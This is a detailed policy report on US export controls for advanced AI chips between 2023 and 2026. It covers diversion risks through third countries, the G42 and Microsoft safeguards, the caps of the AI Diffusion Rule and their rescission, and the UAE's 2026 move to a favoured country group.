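The rule's weak point is its reliance on a seller's "knowledge". A company counts as knowing if it is aware that a violation is likely, and CSET notes that the law attributes one employee's knowledge to the whole firm. Even so, a seller who asks reasonable questions and is given convincing but false answers may not have broken the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was unsure how well sellers could apply the test, and asked the public how to define a company's headquarters and whether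 sellers could get the information they would need to assess a foreign buyer. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement was still in force.

Chinese companies could also design restricted chips themselves and try to have them made abroad. TSMC and other contract manufacturers can't easily work out a chip's TPP from the design files a customer sends. BIS told them to treat any design with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors as a red flag if the order came from a listed country or a company headquartered in a D:5 country.

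### One order, five buyers

Suppose that in late November 2023 five companies each order 1,000 H100s from the same seller. Each order is worth about $34 million at the chip's release price and would fill 125 standard eight-chip servers. None of the buyers is on the Entity List, and nothing suggests a military use.

| Buyer | Test that decides | License needed? | BIS's starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
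| Emirati company in the UAE | Destination: in D:4, not in A:5 or A:6 | Yes | Approval |
| Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | Destination: in D:4, not in A:5 or A:6 | Yes | Approval |
| Israeli company in Israel | Destination: in D:4, but exempt through A:6 | No | None |
| Singaporean company in Singapore | Destination: not in any listed group | No | None |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | Headquarters | Yes, if the seller knows of the parent | Denial |

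The Emirati and Saudi companies would probably get their chips, but it is uncertain how long they would wait, and BIS might restrict who could use the chips. If either were a subsidiary of a Chinese company, the destination test would still trigger the license requirement, but BIS would apply a presumption of denial. The Israeli and Singaporean companies could receive their chips without BIS approval.

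The two orders in Singapore could look identical to a seller. Both might come from a recently registered company with a local address, a local bank account and a plan for a data center. The only legal difference is the parent company, and a Chinese buyer could hide its parent by registering the company in a local associate's name. The seller might then see no reason to apply for a license, in which case BIS would receive no application for either order and could not compare them.

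After delivery, the Singaporean company would need a license to send its 1,000 chips on to Shenzhen, but BIS would have had no chance to vet the company before the chips arrived. If the company instead kept the chips in Singapore and rented them to a Chinese AI developer, it would not need a license under either test.

### What a country list can catch

A country list is easy to apply because a seller always needs a delivery address and can check it against the list without investigating the buyer or judging its honesty. A list is therefore well suited to large, open orders such as those the Saudi and Emirati institutions had placed in 2023.

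BIS also required exporters to print the classification of advanced AI chips and servers on the commercial invoice, so that foreign resellers would know the product was controlled and would find it harder to claim they didn't. Foreign companies had asked for this because they found it hard to tell which goods fell under American rules.

The rule's weakness was its choice of countries. On the public evidence at the time, it added checks where re-routing was a plausible risk but not where vendors said it was already happening. The list included Haiti, South Sudan and the Central African Republic, which were unlikely sites for a large AI data center, but left out Singapore and Malaysia, two busy hubs for electronics and data centers. Chinese vendors had told Reuters in mid-2023 that some of their chips came through companies registered in India, Taiwan and Singapore, none of which was on the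 list, and had not mentioned the Gulf.

The omission also gave buyers an easy way around the new requirement. Someone who wanted chips for China and expected questions in Dubai could set up a company in Kuala Lumpur instead and ship the chips on from there just as easily. A license requirement in one country can stop a buyer who needs the chips there, such as a Saudi university, but it does much less to stop an intermediary who can route them through any country.

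There were reasons not to require licenses for every sale to the hubs. Singapore and Malaysia handle a great deal of legitimate trade, and licensing all of it would have meant far more than 200 applications a year and delays for both American and local cloud companies. The headquarters rule did cover openly Chinese buyers there, but BIS had to rely on sellers to spot the disguised buyers, who were the most likely to send chips on to China.

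CNAS proposed a middle course in its February 2024 comments. It urged BIS to create new country groups based on the risk of AI chip diversion, instead of using groups created for other purposes. It also recommended a chip registry and random inspections to check whether chips were still where buyers had said they would be. New groups alone would have fixed the mismatch between the list of countries and the known smuggling routes, at least until smugglers switched to other routes.

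According to the comments, a diverted order of 1,000 restricted chips would not have been enough to train a leading general-purpose model, which took thousands to tens of thousands. But it would have been enough for specialized models for tasks such as writing code, recognizing images or steering robots, which needed only tens to hundreds. CNAS considered it very hard to prevent China from getting quantities that small. It estimated that by 2025 smugglers might be able to bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if BIS did not change its approach to enforcement. That now looks far too low beside Epoch AI's estimate of the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025.

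### The question BIS left open on rented computing

The headquarters rule did not stop Chinese developers from renting chips, although BIS had complained in the preamble that Chinese companies were "accessing and operating" data centers abroad. CSET expected restrictions on such rentals to be a key issue in the coming year.

BIS asked for public comments on rentals instead of regulating them at once. It asked what further rules might be needed when customers use a cloud service to develop large AI models with dangerous capabilities. It suggested that such rules might apply above a certain number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), or above a certain amount of computing or data used in training. BIS also asked cloud providers whether they could comply, and how they would identify a customer building such a model, since an identity check alone would not reveal this.

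BIS also asked about changing the chips themselves. It described a product in which up to 256 AI chips could communicate quickly with one another but could send or receive no more than one gigabyte per second beyond the group. The chips would use cryptographic signatures to recognize the others in their group. A developer could train small and medium-sized models but would struggle to combine thousands of chips to train a very large one, whether it bought, rented or smuggled them. BIS might exempt such products from the controls. It asked for designs that would be difficult to circumvent, with estimates of cost, time to market and likely demand.

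## Negotiated safeguards and country caps, November 2023 to May 2025

Once Gulf companies needed licenses for advanced AI chips, the US government could ask them to change how they did business before it approved a sale. The best documented case is G42, an Abu Dhabi company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser. Between late 2023 and the end of 2024, G42 promised to drop its Chinese suppliers, took Microsoft as an investor and accepted rules about its customers. The US government then approved chips for the partnership. Meanwhile, BIS began setting public terms for such sales, first through a vetting program for data centers and then through caps on chip exports to most countries.

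### The pressure on G42

In November 2023, the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies were worried about G42's work with Huawei and other Chinese companies. Intelligence reports warned that genetic data on millions of Americans and others could reach the Chinese government through these companies, according to *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner*, The Decoder's summary of the article. The CIA had written a classified profile of G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and the Biden administration had urged the company to cut its Chinese ties. Gordon (2023) reported in *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report* that Xiao said he had not finished reading the story.

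About a week later, G42 said it would stop using Chinese hardware suppliers (Confino, 2023, *'We cannot work with both sides'*). The Washington Institute reported that a House committee on competition with China wrote to the Commerce Department in January 2024 about Xiao's links to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies.

G42's promise to remove Huawei equipment is easier to check than its promise to divest from Chinese firms, because an inspector can see whether the equipment is still in a server room. G42 gave up its stakes in Chinese firms, but Axios' *Scoop* (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's controlling owner, had taken them over, which left them under his influence.

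Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee later described the transfer as an apparent attempt to obscure G42's ties to Beijing. They also repeated reports that G42 had supplied American technology that helped China improve its missiles. Their document is partisan and relies on press reports for both points, and the intelligence behind the missile allegation is not public.

### The Microsoft agreement

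In April 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board, and the two companies would support a $1 billion fund for developers. According to GZERO Media's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates*, the New York Times reported that the Biden administration had "largely orchestrated" the deal.

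The safeguards were in an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, the parties were G42 and Microsoft, which drew it up in consultation with the US and UAE governments, according to the companies' press release in wallstreet-online's *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in Abu Dhabi's G42 to Accelerate AI Development*. CRN's *Microsoft To Invest $1.5B In UAE AI Developer G42* reported that G42 described the agreement as binding. The companies promised to obey American and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI. G42 also had to follow a "know your customer" rule to determine who was using Microsoft's technology, according to Atoll Times' *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key U.S. chips and AI technology abroad* (2024).

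The customer rule covered rented computing, which the export rules of the time did not. But the main party able to enforce it was Microsoft, which had a contract with G42 and a seat on its board. Microsoft had also invested $1.5 billion in G42, so it had a conflict of interest. Breaking the agreement would not by itself violate US export law unless BIS had written the same terms into a license.

The companies announced the agreement but did not publish its text, so outsiders could not see what inspections it allowed, what penalties it set or which customers it excluded. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House foreign affairs committee, said in May 2024 that lawmakers had not received a comprehensive briefing, according to TipRanks' *Microsoft's UAE pact could transfer chips, AI tech internationally, Reuters says*. He doubted that the safeguards were strong enough to prevent Chinese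 espionage. He was partly concerned about what might come next, since Smith had told Reuters that the deal could eventually involve sending advanced chips and tools to the UAE, as Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024) reported.

### Licenses slow down

By then, export applications for the Gulf were already moving slowly. In May 2024, a Bloomberg article, reprinted by AJOT as *US Is Slowing AI Chip Exports to Middle East by Nvidia, AMD*, reported that American officials had delayed or failed to answer applications for large shipments over the preceding weeks, including sales to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that officials wanted time for a security review and a strategy for chips abroad, including who would manage and guard the data centers. Officials had not decided what counted as a large shipment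 or how long the review would take.

The Commerce Department replied that it conducts "extensive due diligence" on the most advanced technologies, without confirming or denying a slowdown. Its head of export administration, Thea Kendler, visited the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait that month. Part of the concern was that Chinese companies might use chips in Gulf data centers. Saudi Arabia had just agreed to let Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, build a research center in Riyadh.

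Delays gave Washington bargaining power, even though BIS still officially reviewed these applications under a presumption of approval. AJOT describes export licenses as a major part of the negotiations over Microsoft's investment.

In September 2024, Smith told the Financial Times that the US government needed to provide "clarity and consistency" on export controls. Axios reported that by December 7, nearly eight months after Microsoft announced the investment, Washington had cleared advanced chips for the partnership. The pressure produced commitments that the country list alone could not have secured, but no public record shows how well G42 kept them.

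### Approving data centers in advance

In October 2024, BIS published a rule opening its validated end user program to data centers in any country where advanced AI chips needed a license, except D:5 countries (Federal Register, 2024). The program, which had covered only China and India, lets suppliers ship listed items to buyers vetted in advance without a separate license each time. The rule gave data centers a more standardized way to earn approval.

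An applicant had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented this, and disclose any business with organizations on US restricted lists. It had to explain who could enter the building, who could log in to the machines and how it monitored activity. Its supply chain had to be free of prohibited vendors. It also had to document how much computing each planned use would need. This could help reviewers notice capacity with no declared purpose, which might be meant for an undisclosed customer.

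Washington expected the applicant's government to give assurances that the technology would be used safely and securely. The Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy reviewed the application. If they approved it, the company had to admit American officials for on-site reviews and report twice a year on its chips, its customers and how those customers used the computing. BIS could also bar the company from supplying more than a set amount of computing to entities or countries of concern.

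In return, the company could receive nearly everything its data center needed from abroad without a license for each shipment. Approval covered particular sites in one country. The company could not pass the chips to anyone else without separate permission, and BIS could suspend or revoke its status.

The program's main advance over the Microsoft agreement was that the US government itself could inspect the site and punish a breach by stopping shipments. BIS expected only ten applications, and buyers could apply for ordinary licenses instead. Friedland (2024) noted in *Commerce Considering Country-Specific Chip Export Caps* that the Biden administration was already considering a limit on licenses for individual countries, especially the Gulf states.

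### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration released those caps on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to export top data-center chips anywhere in the world but exempted some buyers. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) called it one of the administration's most ambitious economic and technology policies.

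Lawyers and journalists soon described the rule as having three tiers. The terms below come from the regulatory text in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) and apply to chips in the strictest category, such as the H100.

| Tier | Countries | Terms for a buyer based there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No license for chips used in tier 1 countries |
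| 2 | Every country not in tier 1 or 3, including Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Israel, India, Singapore and Malaysia | Presumption of approval until the country reaches its cap, then denial |
| 3 | Macau and the D:5 countries, including China, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon and Syria | Presumption of denial |

The license requirement depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it was building. An Emirati company building a data center in France would have needed a license, but a French company would not.

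The Gulf states already needed licenses, so for them the cap was the new element. For Singapore and Malaysia, the license requirement was also new, and it addressed the most obvious gap in the October 2023 list. Israel, which BIS had exempted in 2023, now faced the same cap as Saudi Arabia, as did the 17 of 27 European Union members outside tier 1.

### The caps in H100s

The rule stated its limits in total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the basic country cap of 790,000,000 TPP was equivalent to about 49,900 H100s.

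| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| One country whose government gives assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| One approved company in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same company, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 269,900 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,900 |

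These results match the rounded figures of 1,700, 50,000, 100,000 and 320,000 advanced chips in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Because the caps were set in TPP, a newer chip with twice the performance of an H100 would have used twice as much of a country's allowance.

The country cap covered the whole three-year period, and BIS would publish a running total of the TPP it had licensed for each country since the start of 2025. A government could raise its cap by up to 100% if it gave Washington assurances. The White House described these as agreements to align the country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

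### Small orders

A buyer outside tier 3 could receive the equivalent of 1,700 H100s each calendar year without a license, and these chips did not count toward its country's cap. The White House said the overwhelming majority of orders were this small, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations. Under the exemption, KAUST, the Saudi university, could have received the 3,000 H100s it ordered in 2023 without a license if delivery had been spread over two years.

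The rule's drafting left some doubt about whether the small-order exemption applied in the Gulf. A separate list of the exceptions available for these chips in D:4 countries, which include Saudi Arabia and the UAE, did not mention it. The omission may have been a mistake, since the exemption's text excluded only Macau, D:5 countries and companies headquartered there.

BIS tried to stop buyers from splitting large orders. All subsidiaries of a parent company shared one allowance, and the buyer had to certify that this allowance had not already been used up. Exporters had to sell directly to the final owner, not through distributors, according to the official notice *New BIS License Type C75*. They also had to notify BIS before sending a shipment with a combined TPP of 3.2 million, or about 200 H100s.

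A smuggler could still have set up several companies with no visible connection to each other. Ten such companies could together have ordered 17,000 H100s in a year, about a third of a country's cap, without BIS reviewing an application.

### Where approved companies could put their chips

The rule split the data center program in two. A company based in tier 1 could become a universal validated end user and build in any country outside tier 3 under a single approval. A company from tier 1 or tier 2 could become a national validated end user, with a separate approval and allowance for each country. Chips owned by either kind of company did not count toward the host country's cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

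Universal companies had no fixed limit in TPP. They had to observe percentages of their total AI computing power:

- no more than 25% outside tier 1;
- no more than 7% in any one country outside tier 1;
- for American companies, no more than 50% outside the United States.

An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of 1 million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in tier 2 countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, including the UAE, so it would have needed at least four countries to place all 250,000.

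Approved companies also had to meet security standards. The rule prohibited windows in the core server areas and required either constant guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Companies could not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese manufacturers. An applicant for national status had to explain how it would show that its chips were still in the approved country, for example by timing signals between its data center and nearby secure servers.

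The placement rules also covered some rented computing. Without permission from BIS, an approved company could not train the most advanced closed AI models outside tier 1, or rent chips to a company based outside tier 1 to train such models. A closed model is one whose developer does not publish its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Customers could still rent chips to run existing models.

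### What a Gulf state could have bought

Without assurances or approved companies, the UAE could have bought about 49,900 H100s under license by the end of 2027, in addition to small orders and any chips it had received before 2025. That is nearly 17 times as many as in the KAUST order, and enough for a serious attempt at training a large model. At the H100's release price, they would have cost about $1.7 billion.

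A cooperative government could have obtained far more. Suppose the UAE had given assurances that doubled its cap, one Emirati company had won national status, and an American company with 1 million H100s had placed its full 7% there:

99,800 + 319,900 + 70,000 = 489,700 H100s

A second approved Emirati company would have had its own allowance of 319,900, so the country cap mainly limited buyers that BIS had not vetted. The UAE as a whole could have exceeded the cap many times over if companies and both governments had accepted the conditions. But an Emirati company with national status would still have needed permission to train a leading closed model in the UAE, even on its own chips.

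### The case for a cap

A license works only if officials judge the buyer correctly. They may approve a company that hides its Chinese customers, or one that is honest when it applies but later changes owners. A cap limits the damage from such mistakes. If every check in one country failed, at most 49,900 H100s could be diverted from its ordinary licensed sales.

Supporters expected the rule to reduce smuggling. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic, an American AI developer with Chinese competitors, called the rule essential to "curbing the illicit smuggling of advanced semiconductors" and asked the Trump administration to keep and strengthen it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* identified diversion through third countries as one of the problems the rule was meant to address.

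BIS also had reasons for the rule that did not depend on the risk of diversion. It wanted to limit the spread of the most advanced models and the largest chip clusters, according to its public information page. The White House said the rule would keep "frontier training at home" and that the United States should not move this technology offshore. Capping sales to a trustworthy buyer makes sense for that purpose, though it does little to prevent diversion.

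The caps offered only partial protection against smuggling. They limited how many chips could be smuggled through one country, but smugglers could use many countries, each with its own allowance. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is about 13 times a single country's basic cap. For national companies, chips that were lost or resold no longer counted toward the allowance. A company that lost 10,000 chips could therefore have replaced them within its allowance, although it would have had to account for the loss in its reports to BIS.

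### The objections

Industry, US partners and allies protested against the rule before May 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Once a country had reached its cap, BIS would have refused further ordinary orders, so chipmakers stood to lose sales even to buyers with good records. Exporters would also have had to collect certificates and calculate the TPP of each order, including for countries where they had previously needed no license.

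Allies objected to their ranking, and CNAS (2025) later wrote that the rule had "sparked backlash" among them. The Indian research institute MP-IDSA, in *Computational Resource Control*, pointed out that Singapore, a trusted US partner, was in the same tier as Yemen. Governments that gave assurances could raise their caps, but the rule listed no conditions under which they could join tier 1.

The Gulf governments had the most ambitious plans at stake. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both wanted to lead their region in AI and depend less on oil. Under the rule, the size of their AI industries would have depended on US approval of individual companies and on allowances that the US government could revise or withdraw.

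A country that reached its cap might also have turned to Huawei. American companies would then have lost business, and China would have gained influence over the country's data centers. This risk was probably small in the short run, because Huawei supplied only a small share of the world's AI chips, and Chinese buyers who could not get Nvidia's best products needed its chips too. A company that wanted validated status could not have relied on Huawei's chips.

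### The announcement of May 13, 2025

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime.

In its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS gave two main reasons: the requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new regulation, and the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler said the administration would share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries, and called the Biden policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

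On the day of the press release, BIS issued guidance on how companies could protect their supply chains against diversion, and warned of possible consequences for letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models. BIS did not say in the press release that diversion had become less of a problem, nor did it explain what would limit the losses if those precautions failed.

BIS promised a replacement without giving a date, and it did not formally remove most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations until November 2026. In practice, chip exports to Singapore and Malaysia still faced no general license requirement. Exports to Saudi Arabia and the UAE still needed licenses under the October 2023 policy, but BIS no longer had a published limit on how many chips it could approve for them.

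## The Gulf agreements and the UAE's new status, May 2025 to July 2026

On May 15, 2025, the Trump administration and the UAE government announced plans for a giant data center campus in Abu Dhabi. Two days earlier, the administration had announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. The two governments had agreed to cooperate on AI, and the UAE had promised to invest in the United States and protect American technology. Over the next 14 months, the administration moved from limiting how many chips the Gulf states could buy to approving particular buyers on negotiated terms. In July 2026, BIS let some buyers in the UAE order advanced AI chips without a license.

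### The framework and the Abu Dhabi campus

The planned campus would have 5 gigawatts of capacity, with 1 gigawatt in the first phase. G42 would build it on ten square miles and run it with several American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The department expected American cloud companies to use the campus to serve people within 2,000 miles of the UAE, who make up nearly half the world's population.

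The computing was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. The two governments also promised to improve identity checks on customers. Both commitments covered rented computing, which the October 2023 rule had not restricted, but they were promises between governments, not export regulations.

The White House said in a statement that the UAE had agreed to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own, according to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters article reprinted by KSL. The UAE also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with "strong protections" against diversion.

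Unnamed sources told Reuters that the UAE might be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Under the Diffusion Rule, a country's basic cap had been equivalent to about 49,900 H100s over three years. The 500,000 figure was never an official limit or license, and the public still knows little about the terms. In August 2026, House Democrats were asking the Commerce Department for the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls or diversion.

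Supporters argued that the deals would tie the Gulf's data centers to American suppliers. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* argues that both the Saudi and the Emirati partnerships keep out Chinese alternatives, open markets for American chips and cloud services, and bring Gulf capital into American AI projects. It also suggests that the United States could build safeguards into the data centers. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, was more cautious. According to The Cipher Brief, he warned that the Chinese Communist Party was seeking indirect access to American technology and called for "verifiable guardrails".

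### From announcements to deliveries

The chips were slow to arrive after the Diffusion Rule ended because the October 2023 license requirement remained in force. By October 2025, the administration had reportedly agreed to let a limited set of companies receive Nvidia chips in the UAE, but G42 was not among them. G42 replied that it had the protocols to both house and own the most advanced chips safely, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

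The approval came in November 2025. The Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's national AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, as announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's and is more than twice as fast. Either approval would therefore have exceeded a country's basic cap under the Diffusion Rule, though both were far smaller than the numbers that had circulated earlier. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) compares them:

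| Company | Sought or announced | Approved in November 2025 | Known deliveries by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 100,000 chips a year | Up to 35,000 | A "first batch" of unknown size |
| Humain | 600,000 chips over three years | Up to 35,000 | Some chips in December 2025, number unknown |

Humain's approval covered about 6% of the total it had advertised. Some Saudi government services were reportedly using Humain's new hardware by mid-2026, but its executives gave few specifics about their plans in a Saudi podcast interview that May.

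According to Just Security, 35,000 of these chips would fill a data center of about 100 megawatts. At that ratio, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus would hold about 350,000 chips and the full 5 gigawatts about 1.75 million. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported in December 2026 that Khazna, a data center company owned by G42, had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was preparing them for operation. Those buildings would have room for about 70,000 chips, twice as many as G42's November 2025 approval allowed, although American companies can also install their own chips on the campus.

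Several disputes inside the US government slowed the sales. The Commerce Department reportedly held back approval while it pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. That dispute had little to do with diversion, since licensing let Washington seek investment as well as security. The State Department hinted at concerns about transferring sensitive technology, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about the UAE's relationship with China.

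The November approvals depended on what the Commerce Department called "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was still discussing with the two companies. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which favored more exports to the Gulf, urged the department to publish the requirements. G42 said it would manage the chips under its Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system it had built and the Commerce Department had approved, according to Inc. Arabia's *The UAE's G42 Receives US Approval for Advanced Artificial Intelligence Chip Exports*. Because the requirements were unpublished, outsiders could not compare that system with them.

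### What the July 2026 rule changed

BIS announced the UAE's new status on July 10, 2026, effective the same day. The official text in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, moves the country from groups D:3 and D:4 to the favored group A:5.

The move had an immediate effect on many goods other than AI chips. Since July, American companies have been able to use the license exception for temporary exports to display, for example, a drone subject to missile technology controls at an Emirati defense fair. BIS also dropped some limits on American support for the UAE's missile and drone programs. Exporters to A:5 countries can normally use a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers certain military items, satellites, and equipment for oil production and nuclear power. For exports to the UAE, however, they can use it only if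 BIS has approved the recipient.

If BIS had changed only the country groups, nearly everyone in the UAE could have received AI chips without a license. The destination test exempts countries in A:5, so only the headquarters rule would still have applied.

BIS closed this opening by first adding the UAE by name to the license requirement for the less powerful controlled chips. For the most powerful chips, it announced that it would continue to enforce the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement in the UAE. That requirement was still in the regulations, but BIS had stopped enforcing it in most countries. An exporter therefore still needs a license unless the final recipient and all end users are UAE government agencies or companies approved for chips.

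Squire Patton Boggs pointed out that the rule mainly widened access to license exceptions for approved recipients, although some press reports had described military goods, satellites and computing hardware as license-free for the UAE. Morgan Lewis likewise concluded that the rule "does not generally ease" exports of advanced computing items to the country. BIS expected the whole rule to reduce license applications by only about 50 a year, though a single application can cover thousands of chips.

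### Who can buy without a license

The approved list has three parts: UAE government agencies, including the armed forces; two Emirati companies; and eight American companies with their subsidiaries. Its effect on different buyers in the UAE is as follows:

| Buyer in the UAE | License needed for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| Government agency | No |
| State-owned corporation or government contractor | Yes, unless separately listed |
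| G42 or Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary | No, but the approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle or xAI | No |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favorably |
| Any other Emirati company | Yes |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes |

If Core42 bought 1,000 chips and later sold 200 of them to a private bank in Dubai, that sale would need a license because the bank is not on the list, even though the chips never left the UAE. If Core42 had ordered those 200 chips for the bank from the start, the original export would have needed a license too.

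The rule leaves unclear whether a company that rents computing from Core42 must also be on the list, because it relies on the EAR's existing definition of an end user and does not mention cloud customers. This matters a great deal for diversion. If customers don't count as end users, BIS has approved the data center's owner without checking the people who will use it. If they do, Core42 could sell very little computing from these chips to outsiders without a license.

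Distributors and other intermediaries do not have to be on the list, so a shipment for Core42 can pass through an unlisted reseller without a license, provided Core42 is the real final recipient. Earlier smuggling often relied on intermediaries, and here BIS would have no license application through which to examine the reseller.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Unlike the 2024 program for approving data centers, the July rule gives the defense and energy departments no formal role. It also sets no comparable reporting or inspection conditions for listed companies and does not limit how many chips they can buy.

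#### The April 2027 deadline and MGX

Under the list's terms, the approvals for G42 and Core42 end automatically on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that the companies would have to apply for authorization to keep their status if they had not "become U.S. companies" by then.

BIS did not define what would make a company American. Incorporating in Delaware would be easy, while moving the headquarters or selling a majority of the shares would be a much greater change. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that US investors will own most of G42. That would not by itself change who rents the chips, but according to Just Security it would probably give the US government more oversight of the company.

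The law firm Steptoe (2026) noted that G42 and Core42 are approved for AI chips and servers but not for Strategic Trade Authorization. The eight American companies are approved for both, so they can also import items such as thermal cameras to guard their data centers.

BIS promised MGX only that it "intends to favorably review" license applications for chips and servers involving the company. The promise appears in one sentence of BIS's explanation, not in the regulation itself, and MGX still needs a license for each sale unless some other exemption applies.

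### The government's reasons

BIS gave several reasons for the upgrade. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a designation that only India then shared. The UAE had also "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. BIS described the country as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and valued its investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. BIS added in its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its own data center construction with investment in American data centers.

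Military cooperation and investment explain why Washington wanted to reward the UAE, but they are not evidence that chips will stay with approved users. For that, BIS relied on the UAE's export controls, calling the country a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and noting that an American export control officer stationed there worked with local authorities. BIS published no inspection results, prosecutions or counts of missing chips to support this assessment.

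Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) welcomed the change because it ended a mismatch between the UAE's status as a close security partner and its country groups, which marked it as a serious diversion risk. This argument has some merit, since the old groups were not designed to measure chip smuggling, but neither was the new group, A:5. The UAE is the only country in A:5 that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes, through which governments coordinate what they restrict, according to the Reuters article *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026).

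### Can Washington trust the host?

When BIS licenses each sale, officials can examine the customer list, attach conditions or refuse, but they lose that opportunity once a buyer is exempt. Freifeld reported that the earlier licenses for G42 had been contentious, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers, and that a former Commerce official thought the new system left no room for debate within the administration. In 2023, BIS had justified requiring licenses for sales to the Gulf partly by the visibility it would gain. With the July rule, it gave up some of that visibility for G42, the Emirati company whose links with China had worried American officials most.

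Just Security argued that the rule made it easier for China to use American chips in Emirati data centers, because license conditions limiting remote access no longer applied. The article overstates the change when it claims that restrictions on the UAE's purchases of AI chips were lifted, since most Emirati companies still need licenses. Its point about remote access is stronger for G42 and Core42, which can now receive new chips without a license that could limit such access. BIS also had no general rule on rented computing until November 2026.

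Approved companies must still comply with Part 744 of the EAR, which restricts exports to certain users and for uses such as weapons development. They also still need a license to send chips on to China or sell them to a Chinese subsidiary. Enforcing these rules in the UAE depends heavily on the companies' own checks and on help from Emirati authorities, and BIS has limited capacity to make up for failings in either. Legis1 reported that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee on July 14 that his enforcement unit was overburdened, as he defended a request for an extra $215 million.

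#### Ties with China

Critics still often objected to the UAE's relationship with China. Domino Theory's *Nvidia's AI Chips Finding New Customers* cited earlier criticism of military cooperation between the two countries. In August 2026, Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that his department had upgraded the UAE's status without showing that the country had fully ended its cooperation with China on AI and technology.

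In their letter, published by Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office (2026), they asked which changes in Emirati conduct had persuaded the department that the risk had gone, and whether the State, Defense and Energy departments had agreed. They wrongly described groups D:3 and D:4 as subject to US arms embargoes, which are the criterion for D:5, but their request for evidence doesn't depend on that mistake.

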